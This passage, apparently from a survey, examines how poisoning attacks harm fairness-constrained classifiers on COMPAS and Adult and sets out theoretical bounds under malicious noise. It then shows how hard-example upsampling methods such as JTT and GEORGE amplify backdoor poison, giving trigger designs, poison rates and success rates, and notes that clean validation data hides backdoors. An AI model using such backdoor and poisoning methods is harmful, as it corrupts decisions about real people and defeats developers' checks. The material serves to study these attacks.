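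Post-processing reaches the same result without fitting the poisoned records. Its accuracy on those records stays close to that of the unconstrained model, and it closes the gap between the groups by making correct predictions wrong, as in the loan example. With either method, the larger group loses more accuracy than the smaller one, whereas in the unconstrained model the smaller group loses more.

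### Results on Adult

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Adult, a census dataset where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 and the protected attribute is gender. They removed only the hardest 10% of records and averaged over 50 runs. Attacks by selection did much less harm here. At 10% contamination, the unconstrained model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 94.0%, that of the reductions model with δ = 0.01 from 93.8% to 91.7%, and that of the post-processed model from 92.7% to 89.3%. With label flips, the worst attacks reduced the unconstrained model to 89.3% and the two strict fair models to about 81%, the accuracy of a constant classifier on this data.

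The smallest group in the Adult dataset is women with high incomes, who make up about 400 of the 15,385 clean training records. The attacker's pool has about three times as many of these records, enough for 7.7% contamination. Beyond that level the attacker has to choose from other groups, and Chang and colleagues found that adding more poison could weaken the attack.

On Adult, random label errors were enough to undo the fairness training. When Chang and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen records, the gap for δ = 0.01 rose from 0.04 to 0.24, while the unconstrained model's gap rose only from 0.07 to 0.08. The group sizes suggest why. About 27% of the pool is women with lower incomes, so 1,538 random flips mislabel roughly 420 of these women as high earners, slightly more than the number of real high-earning women in the training data.

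### How much depends on the set-up

Removing hard examples from COMPAS created the tiny group that the attack exploits. By the paper's percentages, people in the smaller racial group who reoffended were about 16% of the original data. The preliminary model tended to get them wrong, so they are 7% of the cleaned training set and 24% of the attacker's pool. The removal also left the attacker about 630 records from this group to add to the training set, nearly all of them hard examples.

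These are real people with correct labels. If the attacker puts all 211 records in this group, its share of the training data rises to 15.6%, the same as before the cleaning. The records do damage partly because the test set leaves out most people like them. That is not the whole explanation, since the unconstrained models were harmed much less by the same data, and 211 hard examples picked at random lowered the δ = 0.01 model only from 93.5% to 88.2%. But the size of the effect could be quite different on data that has not been cleaned this way.

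Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give some idea of this in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, although they describe no removal of hard examples and their attacker is stronger, able to invent records with any features within a set distance of the centre of a class. They trained linear models for equal true-positive rates and added 10% poison. On Adult, poison labelled as female lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 76.8% and hardly changed fairness. Poison labelled as male lowered accuracy by only about 2 points but raised the gap in true-positive rates from 0.04 to 0.20. On COMPAS, where accuracy started at 65.6%, the same attacks left it between 63.0% and 66.5%. This is not proof of robustness, because a model that already misclassifies about a third of people has less accuracy to lose.

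An existing label-flipping attack did little harm in these experiments. Even at 20% poisoning, accuracy on Adult fell by less than 2 points and the gap did not grow. Chang and colleagues got very different results with random flips on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues had balanced the training data so that high and low earners were equally common, which may have kept high-earning women from being outnumbered. They also used a different fair learner and did not constrain false-positive rates, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. They did not report results for an unconstrained model under attack, so it is unclear whether the constraint increased the harm.

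Contamination of 10% or 20% is also hard for an attacker to achieve. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, varied the amount, using their own selection attack on COMPAS and the reductions approach with δ = 0.07. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.2% at 2.5% contamination, 82.1% at 5% and 79.9% at 15%. Most of the damage therefore occurs well below the levels Chang and colleagues emphasise, at least on data cleaned in the same way.

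### Other fair learners

Van and colleagues also reran the selection attack of Chang and colleagues. They kept the same COMPAS design but used support vector machines, also linear here, and averaged over five runs. They reproduced the loss of accuracy. At 10% contamination, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 81.0% for δ = 0.05, and from 87.7% to 74.0% for exact equalised odds. The loss of fairness was much smaller than in the original. Test gaps under attack ranged from 0.05 at the loosest tolerance to 0.16 for the exact version, where Chang and colleagues had found up to 0.53. The gap grew as the constraint tightened, but at the loosest tolerance it was smaller under attack than on clean data.

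Their tables contain no unconstrained model either, so their results replicate only half the claim. They did compare fairness notions, and found demographic parity less fragile. Their attack on accuracy lowered the accuracy of models trained for equalised odds by 14 to 15 points, and that of models trained for demographic parity by about 5 or 6. For demographic parity, tightening δ from 0.12 to 0.05 also reduced the test gap under attack from 0.17 to 0.08.

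Group size is one likely reason. Demographic parity compares approval rates over everyone in a racial group. The smaller group has about 840 people, so 211 extra records distort its approval rate less than they would distort a rate over 152 people. Van and colleagues offer no explanation and call for theoretical analysis. Jo, Sohn and Lee have since derived bounds on how much data an attacker must corrupt to defeat an equal-opportunity constraint, in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (2022).

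The reductions approach can look like one of the safer choices when there is no attacker. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) tested methods on training data that deliberately under-represented some people or biased their labels. Among the methods that aim at equalised odds, the reductions approach was one of the two whose error rate and unfairness varied least. The poison in Chang and colleagues' experiments is much more concentrated than this bias, because the algorithm picks each record for the damage it does. The 2023 result is probably more relevant to someone worried about careless data collection, though the random flips on Adult suggest that carelessness can be enough to cause harm when one group is very small.

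### Neural networks

All these experiments used linear models or simple relatives of them, and the mechanism may not carry over to large neural networks. A network that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones, has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% in every group. It already satisfies equalised odds on its training data, so the constraint has no effect. Group weights can lose their effect in large networks for much the same reason. The mechanism that Chang and colleagues describe would need either a network that strong regularisation or early stopping prevents from fitting every example, or a constraint that applies to separate data which the attacker has also poisoned.

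Most of the evidence from neural networks concerns other kinds of fairness training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that group-robustness methods could raise an attacker's success rate from 0% to over 97%, but those methods amplify examples that appear to come from minority groups and do not constrain error rates. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) presents the first poisoning attack on deep networks trained to remove demographic information from their internal representations. The attack is meant to make the representations unfair again, rather than to lower accuracy.

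*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports a result that points the other way. The researchers removed information about patients' sex from numerical summaries of chest scans produced by a large neural network. They then flipped the lung-cancer labels of an increasing share of patients of one sex, up to 100%. A model trained on the original summaries had a fairness gap close to 1, while with the debiased summaries the gap never exceeded 0.046. This makes sense because a model that cannot tell men from women cannot learn a false rule for men alone. However, it may partly learn the false rule and apply it to everybody, which a small gap would not reveal. The attack also differs from selection because it corrupts a large group wholesale instead of filling up a small one.

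When several parties train a model together, the outcome seems to depend on the data. *Fairis* tested groups of three participants, one of them dishonest. On a German credit dataset, an existing fairness-aware rule for combining the participants' models reduced the honest participants' gap to 0.33, compared with 0.39 for plain averaging, but did so by giving the attacker very little weight. On Adult, the paper's new rule gave the honest participants no advantage because their models were already so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out.

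*SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, lists poisoning as more effective against group-fair models in general. It cites four papers, including one by Chang and colleagues, and describes their attacks as attempts to increase the disparity between groups. The claim about effectiveness is broader than the direct comparisons support, especially for neural networks.

Nobody seems to have published a test that trains a neural network with and without an equalised-odds constraint and attacks both versions with the same poison. Such a test would not be hard to run, because Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) built *Amulet*, a software library for finding side effects of this kind, which includes both fairness training and backdoor poisoning for neural networks. They measured the side effects of adversarial training, outlier removal and privacy protection, but not those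 of fairness training.

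## What has been proved about fair learning from corrupted data

Theorists have worked out how much harm the best possible attacker can do to the best possible training method, whereas experiments test particular attacks and methods. Most of the theory assumes malicious noise, in which an adversary controls a random fraction α of the training examples.

Without a fairness constraint, the adversary can force a loss of accuracy of order α. Kearns and Li proved this in the 1980s, and Diochnos (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose α is 1% and one rare type of loan applicant makes up 1.01% of the population. In 10,000 training examples, about 100 are genuine applicants of this type. The adversary turns the 100 or so corrupted examples into applicants of the same type with the opposite label. The type then appears in the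 training data equally often with each label, and more data does not help. If the learner (the training algorithm) settles on the wrong label, it misclassifies 1.01% of the population, which is α/(1−α).

The loss need not be much larger. Corruption changes the measured error of any classifier by at most about α, so the classifier with the lowest error on the corrupted data has a true error at most about 2α higher than that of the best classifier.

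Much of the adversary's power comes from choosing the inputs. As Diochnos explains, an adversary who can change only the labels does not prevent learning at any noise rate below one half, provided there is enough data and the true rule is among the candidates. This adversary can corrupt only 1% of the rare type's examples, whereas one who can also invent inputs can direct all the corruption at that type. The fairness results rely on the same strategy, with a minority group in place of the rare type.

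### Two worlds with the same training data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, added fairness to this problem. They considered a learner that must pick from a fixed, finite set of classifiers. For some such sets, they proved, no learner can guarantee near-best accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. The forced loss of accuracy is still of order α, but the excess unfairness is of order α/P₀, where P₀ is the minority's share of the population. For demographic parity, the adversary can raise the fairness gap above that of the best classifier by at least

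$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\},\qquad P_1=1-P_0$$

with probability at least one half. For α = 1% and P₀ = 5%, this is 0.01/(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.106. With two groups of equal size it would be 0.02.

The proof uses four types of applicant and two possible worlds. The shares below are for α = 1% and P₀ = 5%.

| Type | Share | In world A | In world B | Classifier A | Classifier B |
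|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | majority, repays | majority, repays | approves | approves |
| 2 | 4.5% | minority, defaults | minority, defaults | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | 0.5% | minority, repays | majority, defaults | approves | refuses |
| 4 | 0.5% | majority, defaults | minority, repays | refuses | approves |

Classifier A makes no mistakes in world A, and classifier B makes none in world B. In either world, the adversary fills the corrupted examples with applicants of types 3 and 4 as they would appear in the other world. Types 3 and 4 then appear equally often with both descriptions, so the training data has the same distribution in both worlds. Any learner therefore picks the wrong classifier at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

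In this example, the forced increase of 0.106 only makes a very unfair classifier slightly more unfair. In world A, the right classifier approves 10.1% of the minority and 99.5% of the majority, a gap of 0.894. The wrong one approves nobody in the minority and everybody in the majority, a gap of 1. α has to reach about 8.7% before the construction can turn a perfectly fair classifier into a completely unfair one.

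For equal opportunity, the bound depends on the share of the population that is in the minority and has a positive outcome. If half of a 5% minority would repay, that share is 2.5%, and the forced increase in the gap is 0.20.

### Unfairness that accuracy does not reveal

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that the adversary can harm fairness while leaving accuracy at its best possible value. The demographic parity gap then grows by at least α/(2P₀), or 0.10 in the example.

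A small change to the table shows how this can happen. Suppose that applicants of types 3 and 4 all repay in both worlds, and the worlds differ only in which group each type belongs to. Each classifier wrongly refuses one of the two types, so the classifiers are equally accurate in both worlds. But the classifier that approves the minority type has a smaller gap, and the adversary can hide which type that is by adding copies with the groups swapped. Even a clean test set would not expose the problem if the tester measured only accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time if a system does not record the protected attribute when it makes decisions.

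They also proved that simple methods do about as well as anything can. One method minimises the measured error plus λ times the measured gap, where λ sets how much fairness matters. With enough data, the true value of this objective exceeds the best possible value by at most about

$$3\alpha+\lambda\,\frac{4\alpha}{P_0/3+\alpha}$$

This upper bound depends on α and P₀ in the same way as the lower bound, but its constant is much larger. For α = 1% and P₀ = 5%, the fraction multiplying λ is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a gap cannot exceed 1. At α = 0.1% the fraction is 0.23, while the lower bound is 0.011. In practice, the gap for a minority of 5% could lie anywhere between these two values.

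Konstantinov and Lampert point out two ways to avoid the impossibility result. If the set of classifiers includes one that approves everybody, the learner can always choose it and be perfectly fair, though probably not accurate. A small amount of trusted data also helps, since even a few verified applicants of type 3 would show which world is real.

### Randomised classifiers

Blum and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by letting the learner randomise. Their classifiers usually output an ordinary classifier's decision, but with probability p they instead approve the applicant with probability q. Both p and q can differ between groups. This resembles the post-processing that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds.

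Konstantinov and Lampert measure unfairness on clean data. Blum and colleagues instead require the classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data, which is all the learner can check, and then measure how much accuracy it loses on clean data. They describe the earlier paper as proving a constant loss of accuracy. Its theorems actually give a loss of order α and a larger harm in the fairness gap, and they are compatible with the later results.

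Their analysis starts from how far corruption can move a classifier's approval rate in a group that makes up a share r of the population. The change is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

which is the share of the group that is fake when the adversary puts every corrupted example into it. Take 10,000 training examples, of which 500 come from a 5% minority. At α = 1%, about 495 of the 500 survive and 100 fakes join them, so the fakes are 100/595 of the group, or 16.8%. For a group with half the population, the figure is 100/5,050, or 2.0%.

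For demographic parity, the learner can repair this distortion with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the best fair classifier approves half of each group, and the adversary adds 100 minority applicants whom the classifier refuses. The minority approval rate then appears to fall to 41.6%. The learner can restore it to 50% by approving 14.4% of minority applicants at random. This changes the decision for 7.2% of the real minority, or 0.36% of the population. In general, the distortion is large only where the group is small, so the total loss of accuracy is at most 2α/(1−α), whatever the group sizes. Malicious noise therefore reduces accuracy under demographic parity by no more, up to a constant factor, than it does without any constraint.

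In this example, the classifier is exactly fair on the corrupted data, but among real applicants it approves 57.2% of the minority and 50% of the majority, a gap of about 7 points. For a minority of this size, the true gap could be as large as about 17 points. Randomisation protects accuracy but does not remove the unfairness that Konstantinov and Lampert showed to be unavoidable.

### Equal opportunity and the needle in a haystack

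For equal opportunity, Blum and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy is of order √α, where α is the fraction of training data that is corrupted, and that no learner can do better in general. When α is 1%, √α is 10%, which is ten times as large.

In the hard case, the minority makes up a fraction √α of the data, where α is the fraction the adversary corrupts. Suppose α is 1%, so that 1,000 of 10,000 training examples come from the minority. Suppose also that half of each group repaid and that some classifier is perfect on the clean data. The adversary replaces a random 1% of the examples with 100 that look exactly like minority defaulters but are labeled "repaid". The data now appears to contain about 595 minority applicants who repaid, of whom the perfect classifier approves only 495. Its apparent true-positive rate is therefore 83.2% in the minority, compared with 100% in the majority.

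The learner can close this gap by approving the minority's defaulters as well, which misclassifies 5% of the population. It can instead refuse 16.8% of the majority's good borrowers, which misclassifies 7.6%. Any mixture of the two misclassifies at least 5%, so corrupting 1% of the data lowers accuracy by 5 points. To avoid the loss, the learner would have to tell the fakes from real defaulters with identical features. Blum and colleagues compare a similar task to finding a needle in a haystack.

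Random approvals worked for demographic parity because every changed decision moved the approval rate. The true-positive rate, however, counts only people with a positive outcome. When the learner approves minority applicants at random to raise that rate, it also approves applicants who will default, and those approvals are mistakes that don't affect the rate.

The square root comes from the choice between the two repairs. Giving up on the minority adds at most r to the error, where r is the minority's share of the data, and matching the distortion in the majority adds about α/r. The adversary does the most damage when these are equal, at r = √α, because giving up on a much smaller minority adds little error, as does matching the smaller distortion in a much larger one.

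### Equalised odds and duplicated examples

Under equalised odds, a learner cannot simply accept errors on the minority to stay accurate on the majority. Suppose the minority has only 100 of the 10,000 examples, and the adversary adds a copy of each with the opposite label. Every minority applicant labelled as a repayer now has an identical copy labelled as a defaulter. Any classifier, randomised or not, must approve the two at the same rate, so its true-positive and false-positive rates in the minority are equal. Equalised odds then forces the two rates to be equal in the majority too. If half the majority repays, the classifier misclassifies half of it. Under equal opportunity, the same attack would add only about half a percentage point of error, because the learner could approve the whole minority and still classify the majority perfectly.

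The same trick works against predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. This share appears to be 50% in the minority, and matching it in the majority again means 50% error. The definition also requires some approvals in each group, which rules out refusing the whole minority.

Minimax error, the goal of minimizing the worst group's error, also fails. If a group is about as small as the corrupted fraction of the data, the adversary can raise that group's error by a constant amount. This lowers worst-group accuracy but need not harm the majority. Blum and colleagues treat this case only informally, but it applies directly to the goal of group DRO.

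Calibration is much less sensitive to corruption. It requires that among people with a given predicted probability, say 60%, the outcome occurs 60% of the time in every group. After the corruption, the learner can adjust each group's predictions separately. Each prediction shifts by at most the share of corrupted examples among those that received it, and these shifts total order α. The learner may still give every member of a tiny minority a useless prediction of 50%, but this hardly affects overall accuracy. If the groups must also receive each prediction at the same rate, a condition that Blum and colleagues call parity calibration, the majority has to receive the same 50% predictions and the loss becomes constant.

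| Fairness notion | Worst-case loss of accuracy | Minority's share in the hardest known case |
|---|---|---|
| None | order α | no minority needed |
| Demographic parity | order α | any |
| Calibration | order α | any |
| Equal opportunity | order √α | about √α |
| Equalised odds | constant | α or less |
| Predictive parity | constant | about α |
| Parity calibration | constant | about α |
| Minimax error | constant, on the worst group | about α |

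This order agrees with the experiments of Van and colleagues, in which poisoning lowered accuracy much less under demographic parity than under equalised odds.

### How small the minority has to be

With 1% corruption, the proof of a constant loss under equalised odds applies only when the minority makes up no more than 1% of the data. The duplication attack is weaker against larger groups. Suppose that, in the same set-up, the adversary adds equal numbers of defaulters labelled as repayers and repayers labelled as defaulters. With a 5% minority, the best available true-positive and false-positive rates for that group become 83.2% and 16.8%. Matching them in the majority lowers overall accuracy by 16 percentage points. The loss is 3.8 points with a 20% minority and 1 point with equal groups.

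These theorems also require the fairness constraint to hold exactly. A learner that tolerates a gap of 0.1 would not need to correct a distortion of 0.02, the most that 1% corruption can cause in a group with half the population. It would still have to correct part of the 0.168 distortion possible in a 5% minority. In the attack on COMPAS that Chang and colleagues tested, the attacker supplied 9% of the training data and the smallest subgroup made up 7% of the clean records, which is well inside the dangerous range.

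Blum and colleagues also assume that some available classifier satisfies the fairness constraint on clean data and that positive outcomes are not too rare in any group. They assume unlimited data and show that a good classifier exists, but they do not give an efficient way to find it.

### Assuming a minimum group size

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained guarantees by assuming that no group is tiny. Their adversary is stronger in one respect, because it sees the whole sample and chooses which fraction α of the examples to corrupt. But in their main model it can change only the protected attributes, as when people misreport their race or software guesses it wrongly. They extend the guarantees to nasty noise, in which the adversary can also change the features and labels of the examples it chooses.

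They measure fairness as a ratio, for example the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest. They assume that under the best fair classifier, the approved members of each group make up at least a known share λ of the population. If the minority is 20% of the population and the classifier approves half of it, λ is 10%. The learner considers only classifiers whose approvals in each group make up at least about λ−α of the training data. This excludes classifiers that look fair because of a handful of records. In a dataset of 10,000 records, the adversary could greatly change the measured fairness of a classifier that approves 20 minority applicants, but would have much less effect on one that approves 1,000.

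With enough data, the resulting classifier has an error within about 2α of the best fair classifier's, and its fairness ratio falls short of the target τ by at most about

$$\frac{8\alpha\tau}{\lambda-2\alpha}$$

For τ = 0.8, λ = 10% and α = 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 0.065, so the ratio is at least about 0.73. At α = 1%, the formula allows a shortfall of 0.8, so it guarantees only that the ratio is at least 0, which is always true.

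Celis and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without a minimum λ, some distributions have a group smaller than the corrupted fraction, however small that fraction is. For a target ratio of 0.8, no learner can then guarantee both an excess error below one half and a ratio above 0.5. Even with the assumption, a learner whose shortfall is much below α/(20λ) has an excess error of at least 5% in some cases. This bound depends on the ratio of corruption to group size, as Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds do.

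Letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt may matter less than it seems. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) considers learning without fairness requirements, and learners that discard examples with identical inputs but opposite labels. A malicious adversary can make such a learner discard a chosen example by adding a copy with the opposite label. By using half the corrupted examples for deletions and half for insertions, it can imitate a nasty adversary with a lower noise rate.

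Researchers have begun to prove similar results for other kinds of learning. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) covers systems that choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards. Such a system is fair if it favours one option over another only when the favoured option's true expected reward is higher. Corruption adds a loss proportional to the total corruption, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable. There is less theory on training shared between several parties. *Fairis* cites a recent survey of fairness in that setting, which catalogues dozens of works but does not cover attacks on the fairness mechanism.

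### When equal opportunity repairs the data

Corruption can be much milder when no adversary chooses it, and a fairness constraint may then improve accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied training data that is accurate for one group and biased against another. In lending data, for example, some of the disadvantaged group's creditworthy borrowers, chosen at random, are missing or recorded as defaulters.

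Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong about a third of people in each group, and the data omits, at random, two thirds of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers. Of every 900 people in that group whom this classifier would approve, 600 repay and 300 default, but the data contains only 200 of the repayers. Ordinary training would refuse them all, because defaulters outnumber repayers in the data. Equal opportunity requires approving the same share of good borrowers in both groups, so refusing the whole disadvantaged group would mean refusing the other group's good borrowers too, which would produce many errors on that group's unbiased data. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because omitting good borrowers at random does not change the share of them that it approves. With enough data, training under the constraint recovers this classifier exactly.

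Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, $e$ the best classifier's error rate, β the probability that one of the group's good borrowers stays in the data, and ν the probability that the data then records that person as a defaulter. If no defaulters are missing, the condition for recovery is

$$(1-r)(1-2e)+r\big[(1-e)\,\beta\,(1-2\nu)-e\big]>0$$

The left side is proportional to the number of apparent mistakes the learner would add by refusing the people in both groups whom the best classifier approves. In the example, it is positive whenever the disadvantaged group is less than 75% of the population. Group size therefore has the opposite effect here from its effect under malicious noise. A small disadvantaged group makes learning easier, because most of the data comes from the large group and is sound.

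The ranking of fairness notions also changes. Demographic parity, among the least sensitive notions under malicious noise, can fail when good borrowers are missing from the data. If the best classifier approves half of each group in the example, its approval rate in the disadvantaged group appears to be 42%, so it looks unfair. Equalised odds works as well as equal opportunity when people are missing, but mislabelling causes problems for it, because approving a good borrower recorded as a defaulter counts as a false positive. This is a reason to prefer equal opportunity when expecting prejudiced labels and demographic parity when expecting an attacker.

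Blum and Stangl assume that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that under these assumptions the recovery condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the condition remains sufficient when the error rate varies from person to person, as long as that rate stays below a limit under one half and the groups have equal rates of positive outcomes. For other distributions, they proved a similar result for classifiers that may decline to decide on a small fraction of people but are penalized for doing so.

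All these models assume that the bias is random among people with the same group and outcome. An attacker who selects records, as in the COMPAS experiments, can add good borrowers whom the best classifier rejects. That classifier then no longer satisfies equal opportunity on the training data, so the constraint leads the learner to choose a different one.

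## Why methods that look for hard examples also find poison

Group weighting and group DRO require a group label for each training example, but these labels are often missing. Labelling is expensive, privacy rules may forbid storing the protected attribute, and developers may not know which groups to look for. Several methods therefore infer group membership, usually by assuming that minority examples are hard for an ordinary model. Poisoned and mislabelled examples can be hard too, so these methods may give them extra weight.

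### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary model and stops early, before the model can memorise its training data. It then collects every training example that the model still gets wrong, which form the error set $E$. Finally, it trains a second model on data in which each example from $E$ appears $\lambda$ times (upsampling):

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

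Looking for hard examples works well on clean data. *Just Train Twice* reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used all the group labels, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

The error set is only a rough guide to the minority. On Waterbirds it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 49 of its 257 images (19.1%). More than half were waterbirds on water. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups in the set matters much more than the particular images.

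JTT still needs a few group labels, because developers choose the stopping time and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When these were chosen by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. A validation set of 119 images was enough to avoid this. But a clean validation set contains no backdoor triggers, so it cannot show whether the chosen model has a backdoor.

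### Clusters and graded weights

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in a model's internal representations. It trains an ordinary model, takes the activations just before the output layer and compresses them to fewer dimensions. It then clusters the examples within each class, choosing the number of clusters automatically and splitting large clusters to find small ones. Finally, it applies group DRO with the clusters in place of real groups.

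GEORGE, which needs no group labels even for validation, looks for groups within a class by clustering the model's representations, on the reasoning that if a model makes many more mistakes on one part of a class, that part must lie somewhere different in the representation. On Waterbirds, one cluster captured 91% of the waterbirds on land, though they made up only 19% of the cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, and to 87.3% when the clustering used representations from a separate pretrained network.

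Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives graded weights instead of sorting examples into groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train an ordinary model on 80% of the data and use the other 20% to retrain its last layer. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label of held-out example $i$, the example's weight is

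$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ controls how much difficulty counts. At $\gamma=4.4$, the four Waterbirds groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight, close to equal shares. At that setting, an example that the model gets confidently wrong has 81 times the weight of one from the same class that it gets confidently right. The formula uses the recorded label, so a wrong label can raise an example's weight as much as genuine difficulty can.

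### What the methods did with poisoned data

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues poisoned Waterbirds and CelebA and then applied JTT and GEORGE. They used ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and ran each main experiment three times. They tried three attacks:

- The backdoor attack put a small white square near the corner of images from a large group and gave them the label of the smallest group's class. On Waterbirds, the poison was land birds on land labelled as waterbirds. It made up 1% of the training data.
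- The subpopulation attack also relabelled images from a large group, without the square, to lower accuracy on a chosen group. It used 2% poison.
- The targeted attack made small changes to images from the smallest group and kept their correct labels. The aim was to make the model misclassify five chosen test images. It used 1% poison.

The table shows the percentage of the poison and of the smallest group that each method flagged for extra weight. The last column gives the attack success rate, also as a percentage, when the researchers removed all poison from the flagged set.

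| Method and data | Attack | Poison flagged | Smallest group flagged | Attack success | Success with poison unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Targeted | 100.0 | 96.2 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 0.3 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | 15.8 | 0.4 |

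JTT flagged poison more reliably than either minority group. It flagged only 35% to 39% of the land birds on water, which are easier to learn because they are about three times as common as waterbirds on land. Adding all the poison to the flagged set hardly changed how well the backdoors worked, because JTT had already flagged nearly all of it.

The evidence from the targeted attack is weak. With five test images, a success rate of 20% means that the attack succeeded on one. The average of 13.3% and its reported spread fit one success in each of two runs and none in the third. The difference between 20% and 13.3% would then be one test image in one run.

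The CelebA backdoor would be hard to notice from ordinary performance figures. With the poison upsampled, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% and average accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 79.2% and 83.6% without. The subpopulation attack on Waterbirds was much easier to notice, because average accuracy was 66.0% instead of 90.8%.

The Waterbirds figures also show how much weight the poison gained. Out of every 10,000 training images, JTT flagged 98.5% of the 100 backdoor poison images, 94.6% of the 120 waterbirds on land, 36.9% of the 380 land birds on water and 5.0% of the 9,400 images in the two large groups. The second training set contained each flagged image 100 times.

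| | Images at first | Flagged | Images in second training set | Share of second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 100 | 98.5 | 9,852 | 10.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 120 | 113.5 | 11,359 | 12.4% |
| Land birds on water | 380 | 140.2 | 14,262 | 15.6% |
| Large groups | 9,400 | 470 | 55,930 | 61.2% |

The poison's share rose from 1% to about 11%, nearly the same increase as the smallest group's. The group-weighting formula gives a similar result when the attacker knows the groups, but here the method found the poison by itself.

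### Comparison with ordinary training

The last column of the attack table shows results when JTT upsamples everything it flagged except the poisoned images. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues could exclude exactly those images because they knew which ones they had poisoned. This differs from ordinary training (ERM), which upsamples nothing. In the Waterbirds example, the exclusion leaves 100 poisoned images among about 81,650, or 0.12% of the data, compared with 1% under ERM. The comparison isolates the effect of upsampling the poison, but may understate how well the attack works on an ordinary model.

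The paper compares JTT with ERM only for the subpopulation attack on CelebA:

| Poison | Attack success, JTT | Attack success, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 82.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 46.8% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

With 1% poison, JTT improves accuracy on the worst group by 33 points but lets the attacker reduce accuracy on the victim group by about 14%, so a developer could reasonably choose to use it or not. With 2%, there is little reason to use JTT because most of the gain for the worst group disappears. The attack barely affects ERM at any of these levels.

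The difference was smaller for AFR. With 1% poison, the subpopulation attack succeeded 14.4% of the time against AFR and 5.3% against ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 78.4% for AFR and 70.0% for ERM. The paper's text lists the dataset as MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs, but the caption lists it as CelebA. MultiNLI seems more likely, since ERM's worst-group accuracy in *Just Train Twice* was 67.9% on MultiNLI and only 47.2% on CelebA. If so, this is the paper's only test on text.

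The paper doesn't report the backdoor's success rate under ERM. Models trained with ERM can learn backdoors too, so it is unclear how much of the 97.7% success rate on CelebA is due to JTT.

### The impossibility result

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison has a higher loss than minority examples. So a method that flags every example above some loss threshold cannot flag minority examples without also flagging the poison. The proof covers two classes and one two-valued attribute, such as the background, which gives four clean groups. The attacker flips the labels of examples from one group.

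Let $p_g$ be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label in group $g$. The two class probabilities add up to one, so the average probability for the flipped label is $1-p_g$. The attacker takes the poison from group $m$, where the model does best. If $p_m=0.97$, the model gives the poison's flipped labels an average probability of 0.03.

The first step is to show that this is lower than the average in every clean group. The proof assumes that $p_m$ is higher than the average for poison made from any group:

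$$p_m>1-p_g\quad\text{for every group }g$$

Rearranging gives $1-p_m<p_g$, which is the claim, so this step only restates the assumption. The assumption holds if the model gives waterbirds on land an average probability of 0.20, but fails if the average is 0.02. The paper justifies it on the grounds that realistic attackers can add only a few poisoned examples.

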